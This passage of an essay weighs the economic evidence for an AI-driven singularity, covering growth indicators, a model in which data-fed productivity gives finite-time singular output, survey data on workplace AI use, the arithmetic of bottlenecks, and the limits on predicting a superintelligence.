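Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab added other signs, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. In July they rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two rated strong are the share of income that goes to capital and the share of business assets that consists of software and research. Even these prove little about AI, because both have been rising for many years. The method compares recent values with the level of the trend in 2010, so a series that merely continues an old trend can count as strong evidence.

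Interest rates may be the most useful sign because they could move early. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher return. In July the researchers rated interest rates as mild evidence because rates were high but not clearly outside their historical range. But rates also rise for many ordinary reasons, such as government borrowing, so high rates don't show that investors expect a singularity.

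Nordhaus hoped his tests would give early warning, and they probably would if AI replaced workers one industry at a time. They would work much less well if a company automated its own research first and kept its best systems to itself, because little of that would show up in national statistics until it was over. Projecting a slow trend forward for a century also assumes that nothing will interrupt it, which is the point in dispute.

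Other economists consider explosive growth much more likely. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined twelve arguments for and against it and gave even odds that AI would make the economy grow about ten times as fast by the end of this century. They stressed how uncertain this was. Even if they are right, their estimate only weakly supports a sudden change soon, because the change could come at any time in the next 74 years.

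### An economic version of the informational singularity

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) comes closer than most economic work to the claim that information drives a singularity. In its model, companies collect data as they produce things, and the data make their machines more productive. Data or machines alone can produce only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity.

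A simplified version shows how this happens. Let *K* be the stock of machines, *A* their productivity and *Y* total output, so that *Y* = *AK*. Suppose that more output brings more data, and that productivity rises with output as *A* = *Y*^ω, where ω (omega) is a number between 0 and 1. Then

*Y* = *K*^(1/(1 − ω)).

If companies spend a fixed share *s* of output on new machines, and the machines never wear out,

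d*K*/d*t* = *sK*^(1/(1 − ω)).

This is again the basic equation for singular growth, with an exponent of 1/(1 − ω). If ω is 0.1, doubling output raises productivity by only 7 percent, but the exponent is 1.11. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity in the model, even when the returns to data diminish steeply.

However, a singularity requires that the returns to information never run out. In the scaling law for language models, extra text eventually makes almost no difference to a model of fixed size. If data worked like that across the economy, *A* would level off and growth would be only exponential. Even if the returns never ran out, the machines would still have to be built, so a singularity would require a great many factories as well as information.

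### What firms and workers report so far

Many workplaces now use AI, but so far it has had no obvious effect on the national economy. Phil Trammell of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes that there is still little evidence in the economic data of a rapid wave of automation.

Surveys of workers give conflicting results on whether AI use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites two that found use still rising towards 50 percent and one that found a decline. American firms use AI more than firms elsewhere but expect little increase, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use it more.

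Using AI more doesn't guarantee more output. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive in real work. A programmer who gets code from AI in seconds still has to decide what to build and check that the code works.

Some economists think the gains have already started to appear in the national figures. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter while employment there had fallen. He concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". He may be right about those industries, but they are a small part of the economy, and Stanford's researchers found no break in national productivity growth.

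Kurzweil has noticed the same problem with earlier information technology. In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he says that productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s and calls this a great economic mystery. The enormous increase in information did not cause a comparable increase in output. Official statistics miss some of the benefits, including many free services, but Nordhaus did not find that these omissions concealed a general acceleration.

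### Why superintelligence might be different

Today's AI systems need people to direct them and catch their mistakes, and so they run into the bottlenecks that people create. A superintelligence could do much of the remaining work itself. The arithmetic of bottlenecks suggests that the largest gains would come at the very end:

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of the whole process |
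|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |
| 100 percent | No limit from human work |

Automating the first half of the work in this process only doubles its speed, while automating the remaining half would make a far bigger difference. An economist who studied the process at the halfway point might therefore reasonably conclude that AI's effects were modest. Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

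Slow adoption by existing companies may also be a poor guide to how quickly superintelligent AI would change the world. A bank with forty-year-old computer systems might need years to make good use of AI, but a superintelligence could help start a new bank without them. It could also give human workers detailed instructions before good robots existed. New firms would still need licences, customers and buildings, so starting them would shorten the delay but not remove it.

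Other evidence from the present should carry over quite well to more capable AI. Cells will not divide faster because a more capable system is studying them, and people will still have 24 hours in a day. The surveys, however, cover organisations that use AI as a helpful but unreliable tool, so they provide very little evidence about what would happen if AI could work without the organisation. Neither the surveys nor the historical record of slow adoption can therefore rule out a sudden change.

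### What people could still predict

The usual argument for a singularity in the predictive sense is that predicting what a much more intelligent mind will do would require being just as intelligent.

Chess shows where this argument is right and where it is wrong. A beginner who plays against a leading chess program can't predict its moves. If she could, she could play as well as it does. But she can be almost certain that she will lose. Both are true because the program is much better at chess than she is.

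A superintelligence might be predictable in the same way. If people knew that it was trying to cure a disease and that a cure was possible, they could expect it to find one without knowing what the drug would be. Such predictions require knowing the goal and the strength of the opposition, both of which chess players already know. The rules of chess define winning, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what an advanced AI system is ultimately trying to achieve. When two equally good chess programs play each other, the beginner can't say which will win, and a world with several competing superintelligences might be just as hard to forecast.

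Some predictions about a superintelligence don't require knowing its goals. It would still need energy, could not send a signal faster than light, and could not learn a fact from data that don't contain it. These limits leave a very wide range of futures possible, but they exclude some of the more extreme ones, including any in which a quantity actually becomes infinite.

Even without an impenetrable wall, faster change would reduce how far ahead people could forecast. Suppose people can now make useful forecasts about technology ten years ahead. If progress became ten times as fast, the same amount of change would take one year, so their forecasts would be useful for only about a year. A government that needs three years to pass a law would then be writing rules for a world it could not foresee. To people living through it, this might feel much like Vinge's wall, except that the wall would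 always stay a little way ahead of them.

A change can be hard to predict without being sudden. Nobody in 1925 could have described the world of 2025 in any detail, but the changes in between built up over a century.
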